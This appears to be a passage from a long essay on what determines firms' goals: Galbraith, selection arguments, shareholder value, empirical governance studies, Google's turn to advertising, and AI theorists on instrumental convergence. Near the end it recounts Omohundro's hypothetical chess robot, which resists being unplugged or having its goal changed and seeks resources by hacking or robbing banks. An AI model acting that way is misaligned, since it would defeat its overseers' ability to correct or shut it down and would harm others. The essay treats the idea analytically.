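John Kenneth Galbraith, also an economist, thought that modern technology determined who would win these bargains. In *The New Industrial State* (1967) he compared Ford's first car with its 1964 Mustang. The company sold its first car within months of its founding in 1903, with little capital and about 125 workers. The Mustang took three and a half years to prepare and cost $9 million in engineering and styling and another $50 million in tooling. By then much of the work had to begin long before the first sale, and much of the money went into equipment that was useful for only one model.

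Long and expensive projects need planning by specialists in design, materials, marketing and finance. None of them knows enough to decide alone, so they decide in groups. A chief executive who overrules such a group replaces its information with a guess. Galbraith concluded that power had passed from owners, and to a large extent from chief executives, to everyone who contributes specialised knowledge to decisions. He called these people the "technostructure".

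Galbraith argued that the technical staff of large firms want above all to be free from outside interference. Shareholders and banks interfere when a company loses money, so the staff need a secure minimum of earnings, preferably from profits the firm has kept and can invest without asking anyone. After that they prefer growth, because it creates jobs and promotions for people like themselves, and they enjoy technically impressive work for its own sake. Baumol's model also combines a minimum level of earnings with a preference for growth, but Galbraith added a reason why technology would produce such firms. Perrow's account is similar to Galbraith's.

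Galbraith supported this more with examples and general observation than with measurement, and Ford's history fits the argument poorly. Henry Ford was a controlling owner with no technostructure to answer to, yet he put growth first half a century before the Mustang. Growth may appeal to anyone in charge of a company, whether or not they own it. The argument also depends on specialists being hard to replace. If AI models supplied the specialised knowledge, then by the same reasoning power would return to whoever controlled the models.

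### The selection argument

These theories all assume that a firm can survive while pursuing something besides profit. According to the selection argument, it cannot, because competition removes firms that do not maximise profit. The survivors therefore behave as if they maximise profit, whatever their managers want. If the argument is sound, we can identify a firm's effective goal without asking who runs it.

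Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "maximise" has no clear meaning under uncertainty, because each decision has a range of possible results. One option may have a higher average result but a wider spread than another, so neither is the maximum. Alchian therefore asked what would happen if firms had no foresight at all. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers will be after a day's driving, even though none of them planned to end up there.

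In the same way, an economist can predict what a rise in wages does to an industry even if every employer insists that it has changed nothing. After the rise, firms that happen to use less labour have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm comes to use less labour. Alchian then allowed for some deliberate behaviour. Managers copy firms that have done well, and many business customs, such as standard markups, are imitations of past successes. Some managers copy badly and find something better by accident.

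Milton Friedman turned this into a defence of profit maximisation in 1953. He compared firms to the leaves of a tree, which are densest where there is most sun. Leaves don't calculate, but more of them grow in the light, so they end up arranged as if each had worked out the best position. For firms, the argument has five steps.

1. Firms follow different rules, which may come from calculation, habit or chance.
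2. Some of these rules lead to nearly the same decisions as a well-informed attempt to maximise returns.
3. Firms with such rules prosper and gain resources with which to expand. The others lose resources and can continue only if someone outside keeps supplying money.
4. The first kind of firm therefore comes to dominate the market.
5. Economists can then predict what firms do by treating them all as profit maximisers.

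Both sides of the later dispute have claimed Alchian's article. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of its origins, evolutionary economists praise it for reviving their approach, while more orthodox economists regard it as a powerful defence of maximisation. The article gives little support to the second reading. Alchian wrote that firms survive by making positive profits and need only do better than their actual competitors, just as somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Long survival does not prove much either, because it may be due to luck. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when the players drew level, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

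### Winter's objections

The third and fourth steps need more than Friedman supplied. Winter (1964) began examining what they require in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, and later continued this work with Richard Nelson. In biology, selection works because offspring inherit what made their parents successful. A firm that made a fortune on a lucky guess has nothing comparable to carry forward, and when it expands, it may guess wrong on a larger scale. Selection among firms therefore needs rules that persist from year to year. Nelson and Winter called these rules routines and treated them as the equivalent of genes.

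Successful firms must also use their profits to expand, or they will not displace their competitors. A monopolist like those Veblen described, who earns a lot by producing little, leaves plenty of room for others. Market conditions must also stay the same long enough for one rule to take over. A rule that is best when fuel is cheap may be ruinous when it is expensive, so no rule has time to spread if conditions change every few years. New firms with untested rules also keep entering the market.

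These objections identify conditions the argument needs, but they do not refute it. Nelson and Winter themselves built a model in which prices stay fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. In that model, the firms that behave like profit maximisers win because they earn the most and reinvest their earnings.

### Dutta and Radner: why profit maximisers fail

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached the opposite result by looking at what a firm pays out. In their model, a firm's earnings vary around an average, following a bell curve. The entrepreneur chooses the average and the spread from the combinations that the technology allows, and also decides how much to pay out. The rest stays in the firm as capital. Four assumptions do most of the work:

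- Every choice carries some risk.
- An extra dollar kept in the firm adds less to its average earnings than the interest on a dollar.
- The firm fails when its capital runs out.
- Investors care only about the payouts they can expect, with later payouts worth less.

Profit here means the expected value of all payouts, discounted for delay. Dutta and Radner rejected the more obvious definition, the value of all earnings, because a firm that maximised earnings would never pay its investors anything.

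A dollar kept in the firm insures it against a run of losses. The first dollars are very useful, but each further dollar is less so because the firm is already safer. At some level of capital, another dollar kept in the firm is worth exactly as much to the investors as a dollar paid out. A profit maximiser keeps everything it earns until it reaches that level and pays out everything above it, so its capital never exceeds a fixed ceiling. Even at the ceiling, there is always some chance of a run of losses long enough to ruin the firm, and given unlimited time, that run will happen.

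A firm can escape this by paying out less than it earns on average, because its capital then tends to grow, and more capital lets it survive larger losses. If it starts with capital y, earns m a year on average with variance s, and pays out a steady w a year that is less than m, its chance of never failing is 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s). Suppose average earnings are 10 a year, with a standard deviation of 10 (a variance of 100), and the interest rate is 5 percent. The profit maximiser's ceiling is then about 36. Three firms that start with capital of 36 and pay out in different ways fare as follows.

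| Payout policy | Chance of never failing | Present value of the payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above 36 (maximises profit) | 0% | 200 |
| A steady 8 a year | 76% | 139 |
| A steady 5 a year | 97% | 98 |

Dutta and Radner argue that cautious firms can still raise money, even though investors would rather have 200 than 139, because firms differ in how productive they are and the best ones cannot use all the capital on offer. Investors have to put the rest into weaker firms, and the weakest firm that still gets money sets the return they can demand from everyone, so only the weakest funded firms have to maximise profit. If that return requires payouts worth only 130 from the firm in the example, its entrepreneur can take the remaining 70 as income or spend it on safety.

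If new firms start up every year and a few are cautious enough to last, the number of lasting firms keeps growing. Profit maximisers also start up every year, but they keep failing, so their number stays roughly level and their share of all firms shrinks towards zero.

The theorem gives no time scale for this, and the profit maximiser in the example can expect to last about 620 years. Over the first century it has roughly a 15 percent chance of failure, against 24 percent for the firm that pays out 8, which is most at risk early, before its capital has built up. With a standard deviation of 20, the profit maximiser's expected life falls to about 120 years, which is still longer than most technologies stay the same. The result is therefore a strong argument against the claim that competition must select profit maximisers, but a poor basis for predicting that they will disappear.

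It also counts firms rather than wealth. In an earlier model that Dutta and Radner mention, firms devoted to survival come to dominate the population, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. A profit maximiser that pays its investors well for a century and then fails has still served them well. Dutta and Radner also leave out competition for customers and takeovers. A takeover could remove a manager who piles up capital, and could do so long before the firm is in any trouble.

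### How much competition can force on a firm

Models that include other kinds of competition give mixed results. In *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) found that selection favours profit-maximising firms, but that the resulting markets do not behave in the long run as the usual profit-maximising models predict. Friedman's fifth step may therefore fail even where his fourth holds.

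Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that firms with market power can gain from what he called "spiteful" behaviour, which reduces a firm's own profit but reduces its rivals' profits more. Adding a second firm to Baumol's example illustrates this. If two firms with the original costs share the market and each maximises its own profit, each makes about 26.7 units and earns about 511. If one raises its output to 30 and the other doesn't change its output, the price falls, reducing the first firm's profit by 11 and the second's by 89. If bad times then put the weaker firm out of business, the profit maximiser fails and the survivor looks just like one of Baumol's sales maximisers.

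Competition forces every firm to stay solvent, and for a firm with no advantage over its rivals, that need may determine nearly everything it does. Dutta and Radner found that investors would finance only profit maximisers if anyone could copy the most productive firm at once and without limit. A corner shop or a small farm may be close to that position. A firm with technology that others cannot quickly copy is far from it, and the greater its lead, the more profit it can give up before investors or customers leave. The selection argument is therefore weakest for the most capable firms when they pull ahead.

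The firms that survive in these models may exist to grow, to do research or to keep a family in charge, but they all hold large reserves, because firms without reserves did not survive. This gives some support to the convergence view, at least about money, without assuming that anybody reasoned about what money is good for. It also means that retained cash, like Ford's, is poor evidence of what a firm wants the cash for.

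## Shareholder value and the experiments on ownership, 1970 to the 2010s

Competition leaves a capable firm some freedom to choose its goals, and from the 1970s American economists, investors and lawyers tried to limit that freedom. They argued that managers should serve shareholders, and they changed managers' pay, firms' debts and the risk of takeover. Changes like these, and others in hospitals and nursing homes, let researchers observe how a firm behaves after its structure changes.

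### The executive as the owners' employee

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that competition already makes firms behave as profit maximisers. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) argued that they should maximise profit. He described a corporate executive as an employee of the owners who must run the business as the owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who holds down prices to fight inflation, or cuts pollution further than the law or the company's interests require, is spending other people's money. Friedman argued that such an executive in effect taxes shareholders, customers or workers and decides how to use the proceeds, despite being unelected and knowing little about inflation.

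Friedman's doctrine applies more narrowly than its reputation suggests. The manager of a charitable hospital or school has no duty to make a profit, because its founders didn't set it up to make one, and a sole proprietor may give away as much of his own money as he likes. Friedman also accepted that a company might improve its town to attract better workers, though he thought it hypocritical to call this social responsibility.

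Friedman's advice to executives is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument. If competition removed every firm that sacrificed profit, executives would hardly need the advice. Friedman did suggest that shareholders would dismiss an executive who sacrificed profit and that customers would go elsewhere. But he also called the doctrine of social responsibility "fundamentally subversive", which makes little sense if executives could never act on it.

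In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained why executives might not do what the owners want. Whenever one person hires another to make decisions, the two will probably want different things. The employer can pay for monitoring, and the employee can pay to guarantee good behaviour, for example by accepting an audit. Some decisions will still go against the employer's interests. Jensen and Meckling called the two expenses plus the remaining loss "agency costs".

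Their main example is a founder who sells part of a firm but continues to manage it. By the same arithmetic that Berle and Means used, a founder who keeps 95 percent of the shares loses only 95 cents of each dollar the firm spends on a grander office.

A numerical example shows who pays for this. Suppose the firm is worth $1,000,000 if the founder takes no perks, and that spending F thousand dollars on perks gives the founder enjoyment worth 20√F thousand dollars. A founder who owns a fraction *a* of the shares bears *a*F thousand dollars of the cost, so the best amount for the founder to spend is 100/*a*² thousand dollars.

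| Thousands of dollars | Founder owns everything | Founder has sold half |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on perks | 100 | 400 |
| Value of the firm | 900 | 600 |
| Founder's shares and cash from the sale | 900 | 600 |
| Founder's enjoyment of the perks | 200 | 400 |
| Founder's total | 1,100 | 1,000 |

Investors who foresee the extra spending pay only $300,000 for their half, so the founder bears the whole fall in the firm's value. Even counting the pleasure of the perks, the founder is $100,000 worse off than before, and would pay up to that amount for a contract that credibly ruled out the extra spending.

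Jensen and Meckling thought perks were probably a less serious problem than managers' reluctance to look for new ventures or learn about new technologies. Both take effort and cause anxiety, and a manager with a small stake has less reason to do either. They also denied that a firm has motives. In their view, its behaviour is like that of the wheat market because it results from contracts among many people with conflicting aims. That view fits oddly with a doctrine about what companies should maximise, but it led reformers to focus on the contracts. If managers neglect shareholders because they own too little and nobody is watching them, the obvious remedies are to give them more shares and watch them more closely.

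### Takeovers, debt and stock options

In 1980 only about a fifth of American chief executives' pay depended on the share price, boards tended to side with management, and hostile bids were rare. Over the next ten years, nearly half of major US companies received a takeover offer. Many bidders planned to replace the managers, sell parts of the company and pay out its spare cash.

In a leveraged buyout, investors bought a company mostly with borrowed money and took it off the stock market. Debt often exceeded 80 percent of the company's capital. The chief executive's average stake rose from 1.4 to 6.4 percent, and a small board of investors with large stakes of their own supervised the managers. Buyouts deliberately removed slack, because managers can postpone a dividend, but the company defaults if they miss an interest payment.

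Profits usually improved, though not always by enough to justify the purchase price. The shares and debt of Federated Department Stores traded at $4.25 billion at the start of 1988. Between then and February 1992, after a buyout and a bankruptcy, the company yielded about $5.85 billion, adjusted for stock market movements. The buyer, Campeau, had paid $7.67 billion and went bankrupt. The new structure may well have made Federated more valuable, but the premium paid to the previous shareholders was larger than the entire gain.

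Hostile bids became less common in the 1990s, partly because states passed laws against them. By then many executives held stock options, which let them buy shares at a price fixed in advance and so profit if the share price rose. Tax law encouraged the use of options, since companies could deduct pay above $1 million for their top executives only if it depended on performance. In Chicago Booth's *The Evolution of U.S. Corporate Governance*, the finance professor Steven Kaplan says "we are all Henry Kravis now", because boards and managers had adopted the methods of buyout investors such as Kravis.

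Options could also enrich executives who had done nothing to earn the money, because options pay out when the whole market rises. The legal scholars Bebchuk and Fried argue that executive pay is part of the agency problem as well as a possible remedy, because managers influence the boards that set their pay.

Financial economists often trace the takeovers to deregulation and new information technology, which opened a gap between what companies earned and what they could have earned. By then, pension funds and other institutions had bought enough shares to press companies to close it. If this is right, new material technology changed managers' goals mainly by making it worthwhile for investors to change the structures managers worked within.

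### What companies promised and what they paid for

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, changed its account of corporate purpose twice in forty years. In 1981 it told managers to consider the many groups with a stake in their company. Its *Statement on Corporate Governance* (1997) put stockholders first, and said companies should treat workers, customers and suppliers well because doing so benefits stockholders in the long run. It rejected the idea that a board should balance stockholders' interests against other people's, because the board would then have no criterion for settling conflicts.

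In 2019 the Roundtable replaced this with *Purpose of a Corporation*, a commitment to customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders, in that order, which 181 chief executives signed (Business Roundtable, 2019). A later Roundtable article, *For Long-Term Success, Companies Must Deliver for All Stakeholders*, describes the 1997 principles as telling chief executives to consider only shareholders' interests. This exaggerates the change, because in both years the Roundtable held that a company prospers by treating everyone well. In 1997 it also ranked the groups in case their interests conflicted. In 2019 it called their long-term interests "inseparable" and gave no ranking, so the signatories had committed themselves to very little.

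Some investors took the new wording seriously enough to object. State treasurers responsible for public investments wrote to the Roundtable to demand a return to maximising shareholder value (SFOF, *Five Years of Failure following Redefinition of The Purpose of Corporation*, 2024).

In *What Purpose Do Corporations Purport?* (2023), Rajan, Ramella and Zingales measured how far such language had spread. They collected nearly 9,000 annual letters to shareholders from the 120 largest non-financial and 30 largest financial US companies in each year from 1955 to 2020. They classified several thousand paragraphs by hand, then trained a language model to recognise 13 goals in the rest. In tests, about 85 percent of the model's identifications were right, and it found 81 percent of the goals present.

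Only a third of the letters in 1955 stated any goal, and those that did stated two on average. By 2020 every letter stated at least one, and the average was about seven. Among letters with a goal, the share that mentioned profit or a close equivalent rose from 42 percent in 1955 to 89 percent in 1990, and the rise did not speed up after Friedman's essay. The phrase "shareholder value" spread later and faster, from 6 percent in 1980 to a peak of 59 percent in 1997. Most of these changes came from existing companies changing what they wrote, so the selection argument explains little of them.

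Companies were more likely to use the phrase if institutions owned more of their shares, or if other firms in their industry had recently received takeover bids. The structural view predicts this, but the effect of ownership was modest. A rise of 20 percentage points in institutional ownership, roughly the increase between 1980 and 2000, was associated with a rise of 6 points in the use of the phrase. Its use actually rose about seven times as much over those years.

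Some of the promises look defensive. Companies were more likely to announce environmental goals after the government penalised them for pollution. After 2015, when the opioid epidemic became a public scandal, seven large opioid distributors became more likely to mention 8 of the 13 goals, including ethics.

Pay changed much less than the letters did. By 2020, 45 percent of the companies tied some of their executives' bonuses to non-financial targets, up from about a third in 2008, but at those companies the targets determined only 4 percent of top executives' total pay. Companies that announced an environmental goal scored better on 12 of 37 measures of their programmes and procedures, but on only 3 of 14 measures of results, and worse on 2.

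Rajan and colleagues conclude that most firms pursue shareholder value, treat other people's interests as a means to it, and are opportunistic about what they announce. Executive pay is better evidence of a firm's goals than its letter to shareholders, though a board that sincerely wants to cut pollution might still leave it out of a bonus formula because it is hard to measure. It is also unclear whether shareholders benefited. Companies whose letters mentioned shareholder value grew more slowly over the next five years, but their returns, profits and dividends rose no faster than other companies'. These companies were often already in difficulty, which may explain their slower growth.

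### Managers with less to fear

Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed "business combination" laws. If a raider bought a large block of a company's shares without the board's prior approval, these laws barred the raider for three to five years from merging with the company or selling its assets. That made it hard to borrow for a hostile bid, because raiders usually repaid lenders by selling parts of the target.

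*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) used the laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear from shareholders. A state's law protects the companies incorporated there, wherever their factories are. The study could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company, which gained protection in 1988, and the other by a Californian company, which did not. A local recession would affect both factories, so it could not explain a difference between them.

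Production workers' wages rose by about 1 percent in the protected factories, and white-collar wages by about 4 percent. Firms closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and their overall size didn't change measurably. Productivity fell, and the return on capital fell by nearly 1 percent.

Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers preferred a quiet life. When the threat of takeover receded, managers paid workers more to keep the peace and avoided the trouble of closing or opening plants. If they had been maximising sales, as Baumol proposed, they should have expanded. Their behaviour was close to the reluctance to take on new ventures that Jensen and Meckling had suspected.

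Later researchers doubted that the laws had given managers much protection. Companies could already adopt a "poison pill", which lets every shareholder except the raider buy new shares at a discount, diluting the raider's stake. Cain, McKeon and Solomon (2017), in *Do Takeover Laws Matter?*, examined five decades of hostile bids and found that business combination laws had no discernible effect on the number of bids. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, re-examined nine studies that relied on state takeover laws. The studies' conclusions changed substantially after Karpoff and Wittry allowed for companies' existing defences, other laws, court decisions and lobbying.

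Lobbying matters because some companies had asked for the protection. Greyhound's executives practically wrote Arizona's law, and the insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's. Bertrand and Mullainathan knew this, but argued that most of the protected companies had not lobbied. The finding about bids is harder to answer. If the laws did not reduce takeovers, something else may have caused the differences between the factories, and the claim that managers prefer a quiet life would be more a plausible guess than a measured result.

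Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) tested managers' preferences more directly in *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* They studied eleven companies that had received large sums by winning or settling lawsuits. The money did not improve the companies' business prospects, which were generally poor, so managers who served their shareholders would have paid most of it out. The actual managers tended to keep it and spend it on acquisitions and other projects, and many of the companies also borrowed more. The three economists concluded that the managers wanted their companies to survive and stay independent, with themselves in charge.

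This is a nearly ideal test of what people do with slack, because the money came suddenly and from outside the business. But eleven companies is a small sample, and companies that win huge lawsuits may be unusual. The results also only partly fit the quiet life. Managers who want security might avoid opening factories and still buy other companies, but a firm that buys others grows, while one that only avoids opening factories stays the same size.

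### Changing the owner

On the simplest structural view, nonprofit hospitals should respond less to money than for-profit hospitals do, because they have no shareholders. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) examined this in California, where a new programme in the early 1990s paid extra to hospitals that treated a large share of poor patients. Before then, many private hospitals had left those patients to public ones.

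Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded almost identically. Both began attracting the more profitable poor patients away from public hospitals, put much of the new money into financial assets, and did little to improve care. Public hospitals gained very little, because local governments cut their own subsidies by nearly as much as the programme paid. Duggan found no improvement in the health of the poor.

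The nonprofits' pursuit of money supports the convergence view. Their saving is weaker evidence for it. A hospital that wanted money for its patients should have spent more of it on them, but the managers may have been building reserves against bad years. The study covers one programme in one state and measures how hospitals respond to a payment. Nonprofits could still differ in ways it did not examine, such as which unprofitable services they keep open.

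Ownership had a clearer effect in American nursing homes. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta and three co-authors (2024) used the government's records of individual patients to study nearly 1,700 homes that private equity firms had bought. These firms buy companies with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within a few years.

Comparing death rates directly would have been misleading, because the acquired homes took in healthier patients after the purchase. The researchers therefore relied on how far patients lived from an acquired home. People usually choose a home nearby, so those who live closer to an acquired home are more likely to go there, whatever their health. By this estimate, going to an acquired home raised a short-stay patient's risk of death by about 11 percent of the usual rate. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards fell. An earlier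 version of the study found that the homes spent more on interest, rent and fees to their new owners.

Most American nursing homes were already for-profit, so the purchases mainly replaced one kind of profit-seeking owner with another that had more debt and a shorter time horizon. That is evidence against treating "profit" as a single goal with predictable consequences. The estimate applies only to patients whose choice of home depended on distance. It also can't separate the effects of ownership, debt and new managers, which usually arrived together.

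Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied companies that sell their shares to the public. Of these studies, it is the closest to the case of an AI developer such as Anthropic listing on a stock exchange. Companies that list differ from companies that never try, so Bernstein compared about 1,500 American firms that completed a listing with about 300 that applied and then withdrew. Firms withdrew more often when the technology-heavy NASDAQ index fell in the two months after they applied. Such a fall presumably has little to do with the quality of a particular firm's research, so it affects which firms list somewhat as a lottery would.

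After listing, firms produced about as many patents as before, but other inventors cited those patents about 40 percent less than if the firms had stayed private. Many of the best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The firms also hired new inventors and bought technology from other companies. They seem to have still wanted new technology but become more inclined to buy it, perhaps because public shareholders find a purchase easier to judge than a long research project. Inventors may also have left simply because they could sell their shares. Much of what firms invent is never patented, especially in software, so the 40 percent does not measure the fall in innovation as a whole.

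### Executives who change firms

The best evidence for the leadership view comes from executives who worked at more than one company. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 of them across some 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999. If an executive makes many acquisitions at one company, and the next company also starts making many after the executive arrives, the executive is probably the cause.

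They first estimated how much of the variation in firms' decisions they could explain from each firm's usual behaviour, the year and conditions such as cash flow. Adding the executives' identities raised the share explained by about 11 percentage points for the number of acquisitions and about 5 for the return on assets. Executives also differed consistently in how much they borrowed and invested, and those with business degrees tended to be more aggressive. An executive's second company usually changed its behaviour only after the executive arrived, which makes it less likely that executives simply moved to companies already making those changes.

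But a board that has decided to expand by buying other firms will look for a chief executive with experience of acquisitions, so the new policy reflects the board's decision as much as the executive's taste. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, avoided this problem by studying companies whose chief executives had died, fallen ill or retired at the normal age. Investment and borrowing at these companies changed no more than usual afterwards. Policies did change more when the board had forced the chief executive out. This suggests that many apparent effects of leaders come from the decisions of the people who appoint them.

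Neither study settles who determines a company's goal. An executive who buys competitors and another who builds laboratories may both be trying to maximise profit, so differences in leaders' methods are compatible with the structural view. Large companies rarely appoint anyone who rejects their purpose, so these samples contain few cases that could test the strongest form of the leadership view. Founders with voting control are better cases because boards cannot easily replace them.

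### Why firms in one field grow alike

When nonprofit hospitals pursue the same patients as for-profit ones, and chief executives adopt the same phrases within a few years, it suggests that organisations influence one another. The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) explained how in *The Iron Cage Revisited*. They studied organisational fields, their term for all the producers of similar things together with their suppliers, customers and regulators. A young field contains many different kinds of organisation, which become more alike as the field matures. DiMaggio and Powell identified three pressures that cause this.

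- Coercion comes from governments, funders and others on whom an organisation depends. A charity that receives public money has to adopt the accounts and procedures the government expects.
- Imitation is common when goals are unclear or nobody understands the technology well. Managers then copy organisations that seem successful.
- Professional training gives managers in different organisations the same ideas, because they attended similar schools, belong to the same associations and move between employers.

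One of their cases was a public television station that copied the divisions of a business corporation. The new structure duplicated some services, and the station's executives doubted that it was more efficient, but they thought it would impress the companies the station dealt with. Unlike in the selection argument, no organisation has to fail for the others to become alike, and the practice they share may not work particularly well.

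Resource dependence is part of this theory, since DiMaggio and Powell expected an organisation to grow more like those it depends on. The theory also predicts that a newcomer with an unusual purpose will come under pressure from its lenders, the rivals it copies and the professionals it hires, even if no shareholder complains. The theory is hard to test. Two firms may adopt the same practice because one copied the other or because both found the same solution to the same problem, and the three pressures often act together.

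### Google and the advertising it warned against

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then doctoral students at Stanford University, described their new search engine, Google, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, they wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". One of Google's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they wrote that a search engine that took money from phone companies would have trouble justifying that result. Good results also reduce the need for advertisements, because people find what they want without them. Brin and Page concluded that the academic world should have a competitive, transparent search engine.

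They founded a company instead, and raised $25 million from two venture capital firms in 1999. At first, Google earned some of its money by supplying search results to other websites. It began selling text advertisements in 2000, as the technology boom was ending and investors were growing impatient for profits. Revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003, and more than 90 percent of the 2003 figure came from advertising.

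The founders tried to avoid the bias they had predicted. Google labelled advertisements and kept them apart from the ordinary results, and unlike some rivals, it did not sell places in those results. From 2002 it ranked advertisements by how often people clicked on them as well as by the advertiser's bid, so an advertiser had to bid much more to put an irrelevant advertisement at the top. This made advertisements more useful to searchers and more profitable for Google.

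Before Google listed its shares in August 2004, Page wrote a letter for its prospectus saying that Google was not a conventional company and did not intend to become one. Under the heading "Don't be evil", he argued that shareholders would be better off in the long run if the company did good things for the world, even if it gave up some short-term gains. Henry Ford had told the Michigan court something similar. Because the promise did not require shareholders to give up anything in the long run, it would fit even a strict reading of Delaware law.

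The share structure made the promise more credible. The public received shares with one vote each, while the founders and other insiders held shares with ten, which left executives and directors with about 61 percent of the votes. In 1998, Brin and Page had argued that relying on advertising for money biased search engines. In 2004 they presented their control of the company as protection against shareholders' demands, but it did not reduce the company's dependence on advertisers.

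For the next two decades advertising remained by far Google's largest source of income, even after the company had far more cash than it needed to operate. If the founders had accepted advertising only because they needed the money, they could by then have tried something else. They spent some of their profits on ventures such as self-driving cars but never gave up advertising. This suggests that making money had changed from a constraint into a goal, or that they no longer thought advertising harmful.

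In 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He described a 2020 Google study indicating that the company would lose no search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. He also recognised that Google had long had the best search engine. Advertising had not ruined the product as Brin and Page had feared, but by 2020 its quality apparently depended less on competition than on the choices of the people running Google.

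## What AI theorists said about organisations and their drives, 2008 to 2025

Google's founders kept selling advertisements long after they needed the money. An economist would look for the reason in the company's owners, managers or competitors. From 2008, writers on the dangers of future AI systems developed an explanation that doesn't depend on any of these. They argued that machines with almost any goal would seek resources, and the convergence view applies this argument to companies. Some later writers in the field turned from studying single agents to studying what happens to firms and governments when AI replaces the people in them.

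### Goals that help with other goals

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. His standard example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives it the single goal of winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would buy chess books and lessons. If nothing in its goals counts against it, the robot has a reason to get these by breaking into computers or robbing banks. It would also have a reason to resist being made to play checkers, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro called these aims, which nobody gave the robot, "drives", tendencies that appear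 unless something explicitly counteracts them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) stated the idea more carefully as the "instrumental convergence thesis". Some things help agents achieve their final goals across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably seek them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because an instrumental goal need not feel like an urge. For example, people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, not because they feel an urge to file them.

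The thesis has conditions, and they matter more for firms than for hypothetical AIs. An agent has this reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future. It may deliberately change its goals, for example to reassure partners who would otherwise not trust it to keep a bargain. It may not want more resources if they are hard to get or use. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and, having made them, keeps acquiring resources to check and recheck the count. But it does so only if it can get those resources without giving up anything it cares about. A firm pays for its resources, so a firm with a modest goal has a reason to stop acquiring them.

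Omohundro also argued that an agent should move resources between uses until the last unit in each contributes equally to its goal. By the same reasoning, a firm should keep raising money or buying chips until the last dollar's worth adds no more to its goal than it costs. The argument therefore implies that firms with very different goals will all want resources, but not that they will want equal amounts.

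### Money, compute and influence in a firm

Money fits the argument best, because staff, suppliers and lenders all accept it, so it helps with nearly anything a firm might want. Rudolf Laine, in the essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), gave a reason to expect AGI to make money even more useful. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. At present, a rich firm can't simply buy results, because it has to find talented people. That is hard for managers who lack the talent themselves, and the best candidates may prefer to work elsewhere or start a rival firm. If AI could do the work, a firm could buy as much skilled labour as it had compute to run. Founders with an idea but no money would lose much of their advantage over established firms.

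Compute is useful to fewer firms than money is. In 2008 a chain of bakeries could have used more money, whatever its owners wanted, but it had little use for a data centre. An AI developer needs compute whether it wants to sell models, cure diseases or publish research, so the argument that firms with different goals seek the same resources holds for compute within that industry. It would apply to other industries as models became able to do more of their work, because compute would then supply labour. A new material technology can therefore change what firms pursue without changing their final goals.

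Omohundro added that agents prefer to get resources early, since they can use them for longer and keep others from having them. A developer that buys most of a chipmaker's output for the next two years gets both advantages, and an outsider would struggle to tell which one it wanted.

Influence isn't on Bostrom's list, but one can derive it. A firm that depends on others for permission, contracts or electricity can pursue most goals more easily if it can sway those others. But influence has drawbacks that money lacks. Lobbying makes enemies and attracts attention, and a small firm that no regulator has noticed may do better to stay unnoticed. The case for seeking influence is strongest for firms whose plans a government could block or fund, such as AI developers.

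The reasoning about survival applies less well to firms. The chess robot would not let anyone dismantle it for a good price, but shareholders often accept such an offer for a company. An investor with small stakes in many companies loses nothing when one disappears in a profitable takeover, although its managers may lose their jobs. The managers who spent their lawsuit winnings on keeping their companies independent were probably protecting themselves more than any shareholder goal. A firm's efforts to survive may therefore be better evidence of who controls it than of its purpose.

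In principle, a firm with a mission should be willing to close if a rival could carry out that mission better. But Omohundro noted that an agent is surer of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's, and the same tends to be true of founders.

Firms also protect their goals less well than the robot would. Google's founders tried to protect theirs by keeping most of the votes, but a company's goals depend on its staff and shareholders, who change over time. A lack of money can also change a company's goals. Omohundro allowed that a system that became very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. Something close to this happened when Google's founders, under pressure for profits, began to sell the advertising they had warned against.

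### Companies as superintelligent machines

*The UFAI among us*, an early post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that if companies are agents with goals of their own, they may already be an example of the "unfriendly AI" (UFAI) that AI theorists fear, meaning an AI whose goals conflict with people's. It described corporations as AIs that use humans as components, and suggested that such a system's values could diverge widely from those of its members. It also called corporations poor designs, because they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly.

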